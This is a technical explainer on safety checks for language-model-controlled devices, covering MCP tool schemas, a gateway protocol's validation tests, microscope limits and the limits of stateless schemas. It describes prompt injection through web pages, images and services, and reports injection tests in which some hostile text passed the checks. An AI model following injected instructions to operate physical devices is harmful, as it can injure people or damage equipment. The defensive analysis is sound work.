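# Safety for devices controlled by language models: checks at the gateway and limits on the device

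## How a language model's command reaches a device, and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and it cannot operate a device on its own. Developers have built software that treats part of a model's text as instructions and carries them out, on files and web services and now also on physical equipment such as lamps, door locks, motors, robots and laboratory instruments. A mistaken instruction to a heater can scald someone before anybody has read it, whereas a person misinformed by a chat reply can still ignore it.

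Engineers can catch such mistakes in the program that passes commands from the model to the device, or in the device itself, which can keep to fixed limits whatever command it receives. The choice matters because each has different information. The program can hold a record of who is asking and what that person may do, while the device can measure the temperature with its own thermometer.

### From "warm the water" to a hot element

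Suppose a household has a networked electric kettle with an adjustable temperature, and someone tells the assistant on a phone to "warm the water". The assistant needs an agreed way to operate the kettle. A common choice is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that programs use to offer functions to language models. According to Shah's *Introducing ESP RainMaker MCP Server*, a post from the chip maker Espressif, Anthropic introduced the standard in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those that later adopted it.

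Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user talks to. It keeps the conversation history, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. The host creates clients, and each client exchanges messages with exactly one server, which offers a set of functions. In the kettle example, the server is also the gateway, the program between the model and the device that checks commands and forwards or refuses them. Other builders call the gateway a bridge or an orchestrator.

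Before anything happens, the client asks the server for its list of functions, which MCP calls tools. The kettle's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "heat_kettle",
  "description": "Heat the water to a target temperature",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "temperature": { "type": "number", "minimum": 30, "maximum": 100 },
      "hold_minutes": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 60 }
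    },
    "required": ["temperature"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` is a schema, a machine-readable description of the messages a function accepts, including their fields, the type of each field and its permitted values. MCP does not require a range. This server's author chose the limits of 30 and 100 but did not specify the unit.

The host puts this entry in front of the model together with the user's sentence, and the model has to get from "warm" to a number. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes, describes the task formally: the model must pick a device, one of the services that device offers, and the arguments for the service. Where the request leaves too much open, the right response can be a question to the user. If the model goes ahead, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives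 its arguments:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "heat_kettle",
    "arguments": { "temperature": 40, "hold_minutes": 10 }
  }
}
```

The model can decline at this point. If it does not, the host can still stop the command, because the model's text does nothing until the host's client sends it. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. It also recommends that clients show the user the arguments beforehand. The second recommendation is the useful one for a kettle, because a prompt that reads "Heat the water?" looks the same whether the target is 40 degrees or 98.

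The message then reaches the gateway, where the specification is stricter. Servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit how often a client can call. If the tool does not exist or the request has the wrong structure, the server returns a protocol error, which, according to the specification, a model is likely to have trouble fixing. If a value is out of range, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation that the client should pass to the model so that it can adjust and retry. A refusal at the gateway therefore often leads to another attempt. A model that asked for 150 degrees and received the reply "maximum 100" may well ask for 100 next, which the gateway will accept.

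Many gateways check more than the schema. Some read a manifest, a file that lists a device's functions together with their schemas and the permissions they need. Each permission is a capability, such as "unlock door", and the session must hold it before the model may call the function. (MCP uses the same word for something else, the features that a client or server supports.)

Since the revision of July 2026, MCP itself has kept no session between requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post presents this mainly as a gain in reliability and scale, and points out that a server can still keep its own records. Unless a gateway's author writes code to remember earlier calls, the gateway will treat the fifth request to boil the kettle exactly like the first. The same revision copies the tool's name into the header of the web request, where programs elsewhere on the network can read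 it and block the call without opening the message. Such a program can read the name `heat_kettle` in the header, but not an argument such as 40 unless the server's author has marked that field for copying too. The standard allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values.

After approving the call, the gateway translates it into a message the kettle can receive, often a much shorter one sent over a serial cable, Bluetooth or the home network. The route can be indirect. In Espressif's RainMaker product, Shah explains, the local MCP server passes the request to a command-line tool, which contacts the company's RainMaker backend, which then communicates with the device. One of his sample requests is to schedule a heater for six o'clock on weekday mornings, so the gateway may finish its check many hours before the heater turns on. *IoT-MCP* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes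 a system for reading sensors in which an intermediate server buffers requests, so that a device that drops off the network does not hold up the conversation. With a device that heats or moves, buffering could cause a command to arrive after the situation has changed.

In the kettle, the message reaches the firmware, the software that runs on the device's own processor. The firmware decodes the message, compares the target with the reading from a temperature sensor, and closes a relay, an electrically operated switch that lets current into the heating element. The firmware is the last software that can block the command, and its developer can make it cap the temperature or keep the relay open while a sensor shows that the kettle is empty. After the firmware there may be an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action unless a safe condition holds. In ordinary kettles, this is a strip of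 two bonded metals that bends when it gets too hot and breaks the circuit, whatever the firmware is doing. The heating element comes last and cannot block a command, because it heats up whenever current flows through it.

### Why engineers distrust the caller

Errors in conventional control software can be serious, but a programmer fixed in advance which commands the software could send to a device. Nobody has done this for a language model, and its errors come from several sources.

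Language models sometimes call functions that do not exist. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests for devices that are not in the room, which people may make by mistake. The model should return an error, but it may instead invent the device or operate a different one. Li and colleagues cite unlocked doors and kitchen appliances as worrying cases. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the frequency of such errors has probably changed since.

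A command can also use the wrong unit. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026), which proposes a standard for connecting models to very small devices, gives the example of a model that is asked to "raise the temperature to 72" and sends 72 to a device working in Celsius. An American user means 72 degrees Fahrenheit, a comfortable room temperature of about 22 degrees Celsius, but the command contains only the number. The same thing could happen with the kettle, whose schema has a field called `temperature` but doesn't specify a unit.

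A language model can also misread a request. People say "warm", or complain that the dining room feels like a steamer, and leave the listener to work out what they want. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds that wording alone can change what a robot does. For example, "pick up the red ball from the table" and "grab the red ball off the table" may produce different behaviour.

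The remaining problem is a deliberate attack called prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. The more a system reads, the more openings there are for this attack. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps a ground robot whose planning runs on a nearby server with the help of a language model in the cloud, and counts six points at which data crosses into or out of a protected part of the system. Hostile text can come in with the operator's instructions, through camera images, or from outside services. The cloud provider's model may consult some of those services itself while preparing a reply, and the robot's owner cannot inspect what comes back. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore treat the model as an "untrusted advisor" and never assume that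 its output is safe, correct or in line with policy.

That assumption is sound even if models keep improving. Better models should invent fewer functions and mix up fewer units, but an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally, and the gateway cannot determine from a message which kind of failure caused it. A call for 98 degrees is identical whether the model confused its units, misheard the user or followed an instruction on a recipe site.

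### Two designs

In one design, the gateway does all the checking, and the device carries out any well-formed command it receives. Yang's Device Context Protocol works this way. By default, its devices assume that a trusted gateway has already approved every message. The reason is limited storage. By Yang's estimate, a minimal MCP server takes up 80 to 120 kilobytes of compiled code, while the cheap processors in many household products have only 32 to 64 kilobytes of storage for everything. Placing the checks on a larger computer also keeps the rules for a whole house in one place, where somebody can correct them without touching the devices. Yang acknowledges that this design gives up defence in depth, which means having a second barrier in case the first fails.

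In the other design, the device enforces its own limits, whoever sends the command. Any such restriction is a device-side limit, whether it is in firmware or an interlock. Yang contrasts his protocol with Matter, the smart-home standard, in which devices handle much of the security logic themselves. Matter's role is largely to establish who may give a command, and a device can do that well and still accept a foolish command from an authorised caller. The kettle's temperature cap instead applies to every command, whether it comes from the assistant, a phone app or the button. But the kettle has no access to the conversation, so it cannot detect that the user wanted 40 degrees and the model sent 90.

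Yang's cost argument explains well why a kettle cannot run an MCP server. It is a weaker reason to leave limits out of the kettle, because comparing a number with a maximum takes only a handful of instructions. Checking who sent the message takes much more computation for a tiny processor, because it requires cryptography. A manufacturer can keep the gateway and also build the cap into the kettle, and an ordinary kettle already has a boil-dry switch, however the commands arrive. How much the gateway and the kettle each need to catch depends on what can go wrong.

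### Eight classes of harmful command

The table below sorts commands by what makes them harmful. This is more useful than sorting them by the causes above, because the message doesn't show the cause. For the first rows, a checker can detect the harm from the message alone, given the schema and the list of permissions. For the later rows, it would need other information, such as the intended unit, the water level, the last hour's commands, or the people in the room.

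| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed message | The temperature field contains the word "warm" where the schema requires a number |
| Unknown or ungranted function | The model calls a descaling function the kettle does not have, or a factory reset the session has no permission to use |
| Out-of-range value | The model asks for 150 degrees from a kettle that accepts 30 to 100 |
| In-range value in the wrong unit or for the wrong target | A parent wants a bottle at 98 degrees Fahrenheit, and 98 reaches a kettle that works in Celsius |
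| Value harmful in the present state | A correct call for 90 degrees starts the kettle while it is empty |
| Harmful sequence, rate or duration | An acceptable call to reheat the water repeats every ten minutes all night, until the kettle is dry |
| Permitted action that serves the wrong person or moment | The kettle boils, as asked, when the only person in the kitchen is a toddler |
| Command that never passes the gateway | Someone on the home network sends the kettle its "on" message directly |

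The last class does not require a sophisticated attack. In the RainMaker arrangement, the MCP server wraps a command-line tool, and anyone with a valid login can run that tool directly, which bypasses any rule that exists only in the server.

The class a mistake falls in can depend on the device. A gateway whose schema limits a room thermostat to 30 would refuse Yang's 72, but 72 is a valid setting for the kettle. With robots, the class can also depend on the present state. Huang and colleagues observe that the command to move forward is safe in open space but can be catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The message is identical in both cases, so a gateway that checks only the message must pass both or refuse both.

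## How a gateway checks a command, and what it rejected in tests

Yang's Device Context Protocol (DCP), published in May 2026, is a useful gateway to study because its specification is public and Yang has run its checks on several hundred commands that language models wrote. DCP works underneath MCP. The model sends an ordinary MCP tool call, and the gateway, which Yang calls the Bridge, checks the call and converts it into a much shorter message for the device.

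### The manifest entry for a lamp

The gateway takes its rules from the manifest, which the device's developer writes. In the format that Yang specifies, a lamp's entry for changing the brightness looks like this:

```yaml
name: set_brightness
capability: lamp.write
params:
  level:
    type: float
    range: [0, 100]
    unit: percent
  fade:
    type: duration
    unit: ms
    default: 0
dry_run: true
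idempotent: true
```

`level` is the target brightness, and `fade` is how long the change should take in milliseconds. `dry_run` means the lamp can test the command without carrying it out. `idempotent` is a hint that a retry is safe, because setting a lamp to 60% twice leaves it at 60%.

The function describes a result that a user might want. Device Context Protocol's *DCP* (2026), the project's page on the Python package index, lists this as a design principle. The model can ask for a brightness but has no function for driving a particular pin of the chip.

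DCP makes ranges optional, and the entry gives `fade` only a type and a unit, so the gateway has no limit to check a ten-hour fade against. A missing range hardly matters for a lamp, but in a heater's manifest it could be serious, and the gateway would not detect it.

### One accepted call and one refused call

Before the conversation starts, the lamp's owner issues a token, a short piece of text that lists the session's name, capabilities and expiry time. The token ends with a signature, which the issuing program computes from the rest of the token and a secret key. Nobody without the key can add a permission or extend the expiry time, because the signature would no longer match. Suppose the token grants `lamp.read` and `lamp.write` for one hour.

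The user asks for the lamp at 60%, and the model writes a call to `set_brightness` with `level` set to 60. The gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry time, as it does for every call. It looks up `set_brightness` in the manifest and finds that the function needs `lamp.write`, which the token includes. The value 60 is a number, as the type requires, and lies between 0 and 100. The call omits `fade`, so the default of zero applies. The gateway then sends the command to the lamp, which changes its brightness and returns an acknowledgement.

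If the model sends the value 150, the token, function name and type are all valid, but the value is out of range, so the gateway returns the status `range` and the lamp receives nothing. DCP has four other error statuses. A session with an expired token or without the right permission gets `capability_required`, and a call to a function that does not exist gets `unknown_intent`. A device that currently cannot handle the call returns `busy`, and `denied` covers all other refusals, such as when a message is garbled.

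These checks are all stateless. The gateway compares each message with the manifest and the token, but it does not read the lamp's current state or keep a record of the previous call. Yang also acknowledges that the tokens are coarse. A token with `lamp.write` lets the model call every function that needs this capability, with any value in range, any number of times.

The type check works only if the manifest and the firmware agree on types. Device Context Protocol's release notes, *v0.3.1* (2026), describe an example panel whose manifest declared the length of a tone as a `duration`. The gateway converts durations to decimal numbers, but the panel's firmware expected a whole number, so every request for a tone failed with a range error. The mistake only blocked harmless commands. If firmware accepted a value but misread it, the result could be worse and harder to notice.

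The number in a tool call carries no unit, so the gateway cannot check it against the unit in the manifest. According to the package page, the gateway enforces "range/type/unit checks", but the specification lists only range, type and capability among the things the gateway validates. The unit in the manifest is a label that the gateway's software may show to the model. A model shown `percent` is less likely to send 0.6 for 60%. If it sends 0.6 anyway, the value passes the range check because it is between 0 and 100, and the lamp goes almost dark.

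### Rehearsing a command

If the manifest allows it, the model can ask for a dry run. The gateway sends the same message with a different code in its second byte, and the device has to report what it would do without doing it.

One of the project's sample designs, for a door lock, relies on this. According to Device Context Protocol, the model may rehearse an unlock and learn that the door would go from locked to unlocked. A real unlock needs a separate capability, which the operator typically issues for a short time (five minutes in the sample command). The recommended configuration grants permission only to read the lock's state. This division is sensible because a model that has followed a hostile instruction can still only rehearse, but it depends on the firmware's author making sure that a rehearsal never moves the bolt.

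### The message on the wire

DCP calls the message to the device a frame. It has up to six parts:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 byte | The number 1 |
| Kind | 1 byte | Command, reply, event, error or dry run |
| Sequence number | 2 bytes | A number that the device repeats in its reply, so that the gateway can match the two |
| Function number | 2 bytes | A checksum of the function's name |
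| Arguments | Varies | The values, such as `level` and 60, in a compact binary encoding |
| Authentication code | 16 bytes, optional | A signature over everything before it |

According to the package page, a typical brightness command takes 19 bytes in this format, against roughly 180 for the same call in MCP.

The function number saves space because the device does not have to store or compare long names. Two names could produce the same number, but with 65,536 possible values, the chance of a collision among ten functions is about 1 in 1,500 if the checksums behave randomly. A developer can rule out a collision by comparing the numbers before shipping the device.

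The authentication code is for channels that other equipment shares, such as a public message broker or a cable with several devices on it. Without the code, the device trusts its gateway. With it, the gateway and the device share a secret, and the device can discard any frame whose code does not match. Yang deliberately left out any marker in the frame showing whether a code should be present, because an attacker could change it to "unsigned" and strip the code. Someone therefore has to configure both ends the same way by hand.

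### What the checks cost

Yang measured how much memory the device's part of DCP uses by compiling a lamp program with and without it for an ESP32, a common and inexpensive chip. It added 27.6 KB of flash, the chip's permanent storage, and 0.6 KB of RAM, its working memory. His target was less than 16 KB of flash, but he set it before adding the code for verifying signatures on the device.

An ESP32 typically has megabytes of flash, so 27.6 KB is a small part of it. Yang thought DCP would also fit comfortably on much smaller chips, but he had not yet measured it on one.

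The checks add almost no delay. Yang timed a brightness command and its reply 1,000 times over a serial cable and got a median of 15.60 milliseconds. He then wrote a second firmware for the same board that copies the message format of IoT-MCP, the sensor-reading system from the previous section. According to Yang, IoT-MCP's sample device code doesn't check schemas, ranges or permissions. The second firmware took 15.59 milliseconds. The difference is far smaller than the variation within each run, about 0.4 milliseconds. This is expected, because comparing a few numbers on a desktop computer takes much less time than sending a message over a slow cable.

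### Where a schema can be applied

A gateway is one of several places where software can check a command against a schema. The earliest is inside the model's text generation. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The software that runs the model can exclude every piece that would break the schema before the next one is chosen. Providers usually call this structured output.

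The method works well for field names, types and fixed lists of values. Numeric bounds are harder, because the model generates a number digit by digit. For a whole number from 30 to 100, a first digit from 3 to 9 must be followed by exactly one more digit, and a first digit of 1 must be followed by two zeros. The software has to work out such rules for every bounded field.

At the end of 2025, the major providers' structured-output features handled numeric bounds differently. OpenAI's enforced minimum and maximum values during generation, and Google's accepted them in its schemas. Anthropic's did not enforce them. Instead, Anthropic's software libraries moved the bounds into the field's description, where the model could read them, and checked the finished reply against the original schema. Providers revise these features often, so a developer has to look up what the current version does.

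Even where a provider enforces bounds, the method can hide a model's mistakes in commands to physical devices. Suppose the model is about to write 150 for the kettle, whose limit is 100. After the digit 1, the software permits only zeros, so the command becomes 100 and nobody sees an error. A gateway that received 150 would have refused it, and the user might have learned that something was wrong.

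The second place to check a command is the host program. It receives every tool's schema from the server, so it can check a call before sending it and ask the model for a correction. But the host can check only the calls that pass through it, and another application on the same network may not check anything. The host also depends on what the server reports about its tools. Model Context Protocol lets a server attach notes about how a tool behaves, but it requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server.

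The third place is the server, which is the gateway in the kettle and lamp examples. It is the only one of the three where MCP requires validation, but the tool's author decides how strict the schema is. For a tool without parameters, the specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object, though it also allows one that accepts any object. A server could validate every input against the looser schema and never refuse anything.

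Since July 2026, authors can at least write more precise schemas. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) opens tool schemas to every keyword in the current version of JSON Schema, the general standard for such descriptions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, earlier revisions did not allow the full vocabulary, and developers often left complex conditional rules in the tool's written description or in the application's own code. An author can now add a rule like this to the kettle's schema:

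```json
"if":   { "properties": { "temperature": { "exclusiveMinimum": 90 } } },
"then": { "properties": { "hold_minutes": { "maximum": 10 } } }
```

This rule limits the holding time to ten minutes when the target is above 90 degrees, which makes the kettle less likely to boil dry. The check is still stateless, because it compares two fields of the same message and does not account for how much water is in the kettle.

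In the foundation's sample application for ledger transfers, each call passes through a separate gateway program to the server, which checks the arguments against the schema before the function runs. If the check fails, the server returns an error, and the client software repairs the call and tries again. A server for a heater could work the same way. As with the kettle, a retry could then send a value that nobody asked for.

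The server can also run on the device itself. Espressif's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents a component that does this on several of the company's chips, with sample functions for volume, brightness and colour. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, has a similar library, which supports only tools that reply with text and which Zephyr Project's *MCP Server* marks as experimental. On such a device, the schema check runs on the same processor that controls the hardware, but that alone does not make the schema a device-side limit. If a button or another program on the chip can start the heater without going through the MCP server, the schema does not apply to that command.

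### Testing the gateway on commands from language models

To find out how many bad commands a gateway stops, Yang wrote prompts that invite mistakes or misuse, gave them to language models, and recorded the tool calls. He then ran these calls through the checks of four systems: DCP, MCP without added safeguards ("raw MCP"), IoT-MCP, and OpenAPI, a widely used standard for describing web services. OpenAPI does not fit on the small chips DCP is meant for, so he included it as a reference for what a full schema on a server can do.

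DeepSeek V3, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Zhipu's GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5 produced 675 calls in total. Yang also tried a smaller Qwen model, but its replies contained no tool calls that his software could read. He did not test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He left out prompts that led to no tool call, so the percentages below describe only commands that a model wrote and do not show how often a model declined or asked a question instead.

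The prompts fell into six categories. For the prompt-injection category, Yang used seven attack templates from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on models that use tools, and changed the goals to suit device control. He wrote the other five categories himself. These are the DCP results for four of the six:

| Category | Calls that DCP refused |
|---|---|
| "Reboot" function that the session had no permission to use | 138 of 138 (100%) |
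| Prompt injection | 125 of 160 (78%) |
| Out-of-range value | 11% |
| Unit confusion | 6% |

Raw MCP and IoT-MCP refused none of the reboot calls and about 1% of the injection calls. OpenAPI matched DCP in every category.

The gateway refuses any number outside the declared range. The two figures are low because the models had mostly turned the bad numbers into valid ones before sending them. For instance, a model that a user asks for 500% brightness may send 100. Such commands still count in the category because it is defined by what the prompt asked for.

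Whether such a correction is good depends on the device. A lamp at full brightness is probably close to what the user wanted. With a heater, the highest permitted setting could be a poor guess at what the user meant by an impossible number, and the gateway would receive it as an ordinary command. The unit-confusion result is even harder to interpret. A model that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius correctly and one that fails to convert can both send a number in range, and the gateway will accept both, so the refusal rate cannot distinguish them. A more useful experiment would record what the user wanted and compare it with what the device did.

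The gateway refused all 138 `reboot` calls because the token lacked the capability that `reboot` needs. This check does not depend on the prompt's wording or the choice of model, so a handful of calls would have shown nearly as well that the code works. The same check would have allowed all 138 calls if the owner had granted the permission, so rarely used functions should be left out of everyday tokens.

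The 78% for prompt injection needs the most careful interpretation. According to the release notes, Yang used 295 calls from two models in the first version of the experiment. Many of the injected instructions ended up in the text field of a function that displays a label, and DCP let all of these through because a manifest had no way to restrict text. Yang then added two optional rules, a maximum length and a pattern of permitted characters. In the notes' example, a label may have up to 64 characters, limited to letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. Yang scored the new version on the same calls. The refusal rate was 50%.

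These rules were a reasonable addition, but he chose them after seeing which calls had passed. Attackers who know the rules can write shorter and plainer text, so the rules could reject a smaller share of new attacks. They refuse any text that is too long or contains unusual characters, hostile or not, and accept any text that fits. The 35 injection calls that passed broke none of the declared rules.

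The paper also reports this result inconsistently. The main text gives 78% for DCP and 1% for MCP, but the caption of the results figure gives 50% and 5%. The 50% matches the first run in the release notes, so Yang probably didn't update the caption after enlarging the experiment.

The comparison with MCP also favours DCP, because "raw MCP" in the experiment means a server without declared ranges or permissions. The MCP specification requires servers to control access, and it lets them show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. A server that did this would have stopped the reboot calls too. MCP schemas can also declare ranges and text patterns, and OpenAPI, which has the same kinds of rules, did as well as DCP. The experiment is good evidence that declaring limits and permissions helps, but weaker evidence that a developer needs DCP to declare them, except on chips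 where the alternatives do not fit.

Yang designed both the protocol and the experiment, and he acknowledges several of these limits in the paper. He has not corrected the figures in a later version. The package index still lists 0.3.1, from May 2026, as the current release, and the project's roadmap mentions a benchmark of rejected commands as future work. The same page has a chart with the claim that DCP "catches all six categories", which is hard to reconcile with refusal rates of 11% and 6%. The chart seems to show which kinds of error the manifest can describe, not how many of the models' mistakes a gateway stops.

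### A microscope that refuses to tilt too far

A wrong value is often only a nuisance on small devices like those in the DCP experiment, but it can damage an expensive electron microscope or destroy the specimen. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (Dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes NUANCE-MCP, an MCP server from Northwestern University with 30 functions for operating electron microscopes.

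Each function has a schema that limits its inputs. The server accepts tilts between −80 and +80 degrees for the stage, the platform that holds the specimen. An exposure must last between a thousandth of a second and a minute. When the beam scans the specimen, it may rest on each point for 0.5 to 10,000 microseconds. The server also refuses fields it does not recognise and image regions that extend beyond the image. It checks all of this before it contacts the software that drives the microscope. If a check fails, the error includes the field and the limit, and the server keeps a record that does not depend on the model's account of what happened.

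As a test, dos Reis and Dravid told a model to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The model sent 95, and the server refused the command because the limit is 80. The model reported this to the operator and proposed a tilt within the limit. Most models in Yang's out-of-range tests had instead replaced the impossible number, so a gateway has to handle both behaviors. The refusal was better for the operator, who learned that the request was impossible and could decide what to do next.

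Dos Reis and Dravid tested the server only on a simulator, but it uses the same schemas as a real microscope would, so the tests do show that the server rejects what its schemas forbid. All 120 tests without a language model passed, including 22 of the schemas. Of 15 further tests with a small model running on a local computer, 12 to 15 passed, depending on the run. The failures occurred when the model carried out steps in the wrong order. A schema for single calls cannot catch this, since each call can be valid on its own.

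The tests cannot show whether the limits are right for a particular instrument. For example, many specimen holders touch the lens well before 80 degrees, so a tilt of 60 degrees could pass the schema and still cause a collision. Dos Reis and Dravid left results from real microscopes out of the paper because of a separate intellectual-property disclosure, so other researchers cannot yet judge how the server performs on hardware. They also have a patent application pending on parts of the framework.

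Dos Reis and Dravid are careful about what they claim. They call the property "bounded execution" and explicitly not safety, because the schema guarantees only that no argument outside its limits reaches the instrument. They place it at the bottom of four levels:

1. Schema validation, which NUANCE-MCP provides.
2. Hardware interlocks, such as switches that stop the stage at the end of its travel and mechanisms that protect the vacuum.
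3. Approval by a human operator for risky steps.
4. The facility's own policies and permissions, including who may use the instrument and for how long.

DCP's gateway, by contrast, checks permissions together with the schema. NUANCE-MCP uses "capability" differently, to mean a feature that a given microscope supports, such as tilting the stage. A model that asks for a missing feature gets the reply that the instrument does not support it. Checks at the third and fourth levels determine whether this user may tilt this specimen. A limit switch on the second level would stop the stage at the end of its travel, even if the limit in the schema were wrong.

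## What a schema cannot check

A microscope stage can safely tilt to 60 degrees with some specimen holders but not others, and the command doesn't identify the holder. Every check that examines only one message has this problem. A little notation lets us state exactly when such a check is enough.

### When a fixed set of messages is safe

Let *x* be the state of a device and its surroundings. For a kettle, that includes how much water it holds, how hot the water is, and whether someone has a hand in the steam. Let *U*(*x*) be the set of commands that do no harm in state *x*, and let *S* be the set of messages the schema accepts. *S* does not depend on *x*, so it stays the same when *U*(*x*) changes.

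A gateway that checks only the schema forwards a command whenever it belongs to *S*. This guarantees safety only if

> *S* ⊆ *U*(*x*) for every state *x* that can occur,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If *S* contains even one command that is harmful in some state, the model can send it while the device is in that state, and the gateway will forward it.

A lamp comes close to meeting the condition. Any brightness from 0 to 100% is harmless in nearly any room at any time, so *U*(*x*) hardly varies and a schema can cover it. A kettle does not meet the condition, because its safe power settings depend on the water inside. With a litre of cold water, any setting is safe for a minute or two, but when the kettle is empty, only 0% is safe. A schema that guaranteed safety would therefore only let the model switch the kettle off. For some equipment, such a schema would allow no commands at all.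 For example, a cooling pump may have to run while a machine is hot and stay off while its pipe is open for repair, so no single setting is safe in both states.

Developers normally accept a larger *S* and give up the guarantee. This is reasonable because the schema still blocks commands that are harmful in every state. But a message that passes may still contain the wrong command for that moment.

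JSON Schema, the standard MCP uses for its tool descriptions, makes this limit a rule. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines a schema as a description of a set of values. Under the draft, a validation rule "MUST NOT accept or reject based on third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the message. A separate program may consult other data, but it falls outside the standard. Because of this rule, a developer can test a schema without the device, and an investigator can recheck an old message after an accident and get the same answer.

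A server can add checks that use the current state. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials between containers. The language model names the containers and gives values such as the tilt angle, but not the arm's path. The server checks the fields and types, then the ranges, and then whether the camera system has found the named container. A fixed schema can do the first two checks, but the third needs a list of permitted names that changes whenever somebody puts another cup on the table.

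Hong and colleagues' software also checks each planned movement for collisions against a three-dimensional model of the scene. In a separate test with fruit, one of ten trials still ended in a collision. The camera system had misjudged an object's position near the edge of its view, so the software checked the movement against a wrong estimate of *x*.

### A heater that boils dry on valid commands

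Suppose a 1,000-watt immersion heater sits in one litre of water at 20 °C. Its only function sets the power, from 0 to 100%. Someone asks for hot water, and the model sends 100%.

Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules, and the element supplies one kilojoule per second. The water has to warm by 80 degrees, which takes 335 kilojoules, or about 5.6 minutes. Turning a litre of boiling water into steam takes about 2,260 kilojoules more, or another 37.7 minutes.

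| Time at 100% power | What is in the vessel |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 litre at 20 °C |
| 2.8 minutes | 1 litre at 60 °C, hot enough to scald |
| 5.6 minutes | 1 litre, starting to boil |
| 24 minutes | Half a litre, boiling |
| 43 minutes | No water |

These figures ignore the heat lost to the air and the vessel, so a real heater would take longer. At every point in the table, another call for 100% would pass the schema as the first one did. After the last row, the element heats only itself until a thermal cut-out, if the heater has one, breaks the circuit.

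The time until the vessel is empty is

> *t* = *m* × (4.19 × (100 − *T*) + 2,260) / *P*

seconds, where *m* is the amount of water in litres, *T* its starting temperature in °C and *P* the power in kilowatts. The message determines *P* and contains nothing about *m* or *T*. With half a litre in the vessel, everything happens in half the time. If the litre is already at 95 °C, it boils after about 21 seconds.

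The command also has no duration, so 100% is safe for a full litre of cold water only if somebody sends 0% in time. If the connection to the model drops after the first call, the heater runs dry just as it would if the model repeated the call every minute. A command for five minutes of heating is easier to judge because its effect stops at a known time. It would bring the litre to about 92 °C, provided the vessel actually held a litre at 20 °C.

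### When a range catches the wrong unit

A range check can sometimes catch a unit mistake, even though the gateway cannot tell which unit the model used. The ranges in the examples below are illustrative.

| Device and accepted range | What the user wants | Number sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 7 to 30 °C | 72 °F (22 °C) | 72 | Refused |
| Kettle, 30 to 100 °C | 98 °F (37 °C) | 98 | Accepted; the water nearly boils |
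| Oven, 50 to 250 °C | 225 °F (107 °C) | 225 | Accepted; the food burns |
| Infusion pump, 0.1 to 500 mL per hour | 2 mL per minute (120 mL per hour) | 2 | Accepted; the patient gets a sixtieth of the dose |

The gateway rejects a number in the wrong unit only if it falls outside the range the device accepts. Let *v* be the correct number in the device's unit and *g*(*v*) the same quantity in the other unit. For a Celsius device and a user who thinks in Fahrenheit, *g*(*v*) = 1.8*v* + 32. To catch every such mistake, a range from *a* to *b* must exclude *g*(*v*) for every *v* that somebody might ask for.

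Suppose that people ask only for temperatures the device can reach, so that *v* also runs from *a* to *b*. At household temperatures the Fahrenheit number is always larger than the Celsius one, so the range catches every Fahrenheit number only if the smallest, 1.8*a* + 32, is greater than *b*. For the thermostat the smallest is 44.6, which is well above the limit of 30. For the kettle it is 86, so numbers from 86 to 100 get through. These come from requests for water between 30 and 38 °C. The kettle's range therefore misses the mistakes in which someone wants lukewarm water and gets water close to boiling.

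When two units differ by a constant factor *k*, the condition is simpler. The largest permitted value must be less than *k* times the smallest:

> *b* / *a* < *k*

For millilitres per minute and per hour, *k* is 60, but the pump's largest value is 5,000 times its smallest, so its range catches the mistake only when the intended rate is below 6 mL per hour. A range that starts at zero can never meet the condition, and hardly any useful range can when the factor is small, such as the 2.2 between pounds and kilograms.

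The opposite mistake with the pump is more dangerous. If the pump works in millilitres per minute and the model sends a number meant as millilitres per hour, the patient gets sixty times the intended dose. A limit of 8 mL per minute would reject a value of 120 but accept a value of 6.

### Numbers that the model has already changed

The thermostat's range can catch the unit mistake only if the model sends 72 unchanged. In Yang's tests, models asked for a brightness of 200 mostly sent 100, which helps explain the DCP gateway's low refusal rates of 11% and 6%. A model that treated the thermostat the same way would replace 72 with the nearest permitted value, 30. The gateway would accept 30, and the room would heat to 30 °C instead of 22 °C.

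If the model replaces an out-of-range number with 30, it has in effect done the range check itself, and the gateway's log would show 30 whether the user asked for 30, 72 or 500. A developer could use the tool's description to tell the model to send the requested number unchanged and leave refusals to the server. This makes the mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not follow the description.

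Another option is to add a second field that holds the number exactly as the user gave it. The gateway could then refuse any call in which the two numbers differ, unless a known unit conversion explains the difference. The model writes both fields, so it could change both. Still, a person reading the log would be more likely to find out what went wrong.

### Text fields

Numeric limits work partly because nearby numbers have similar effects. A lamp at 61% looks much like a lamp at 60%. Text has no such order, and a small change in wording can reverse its meaning.

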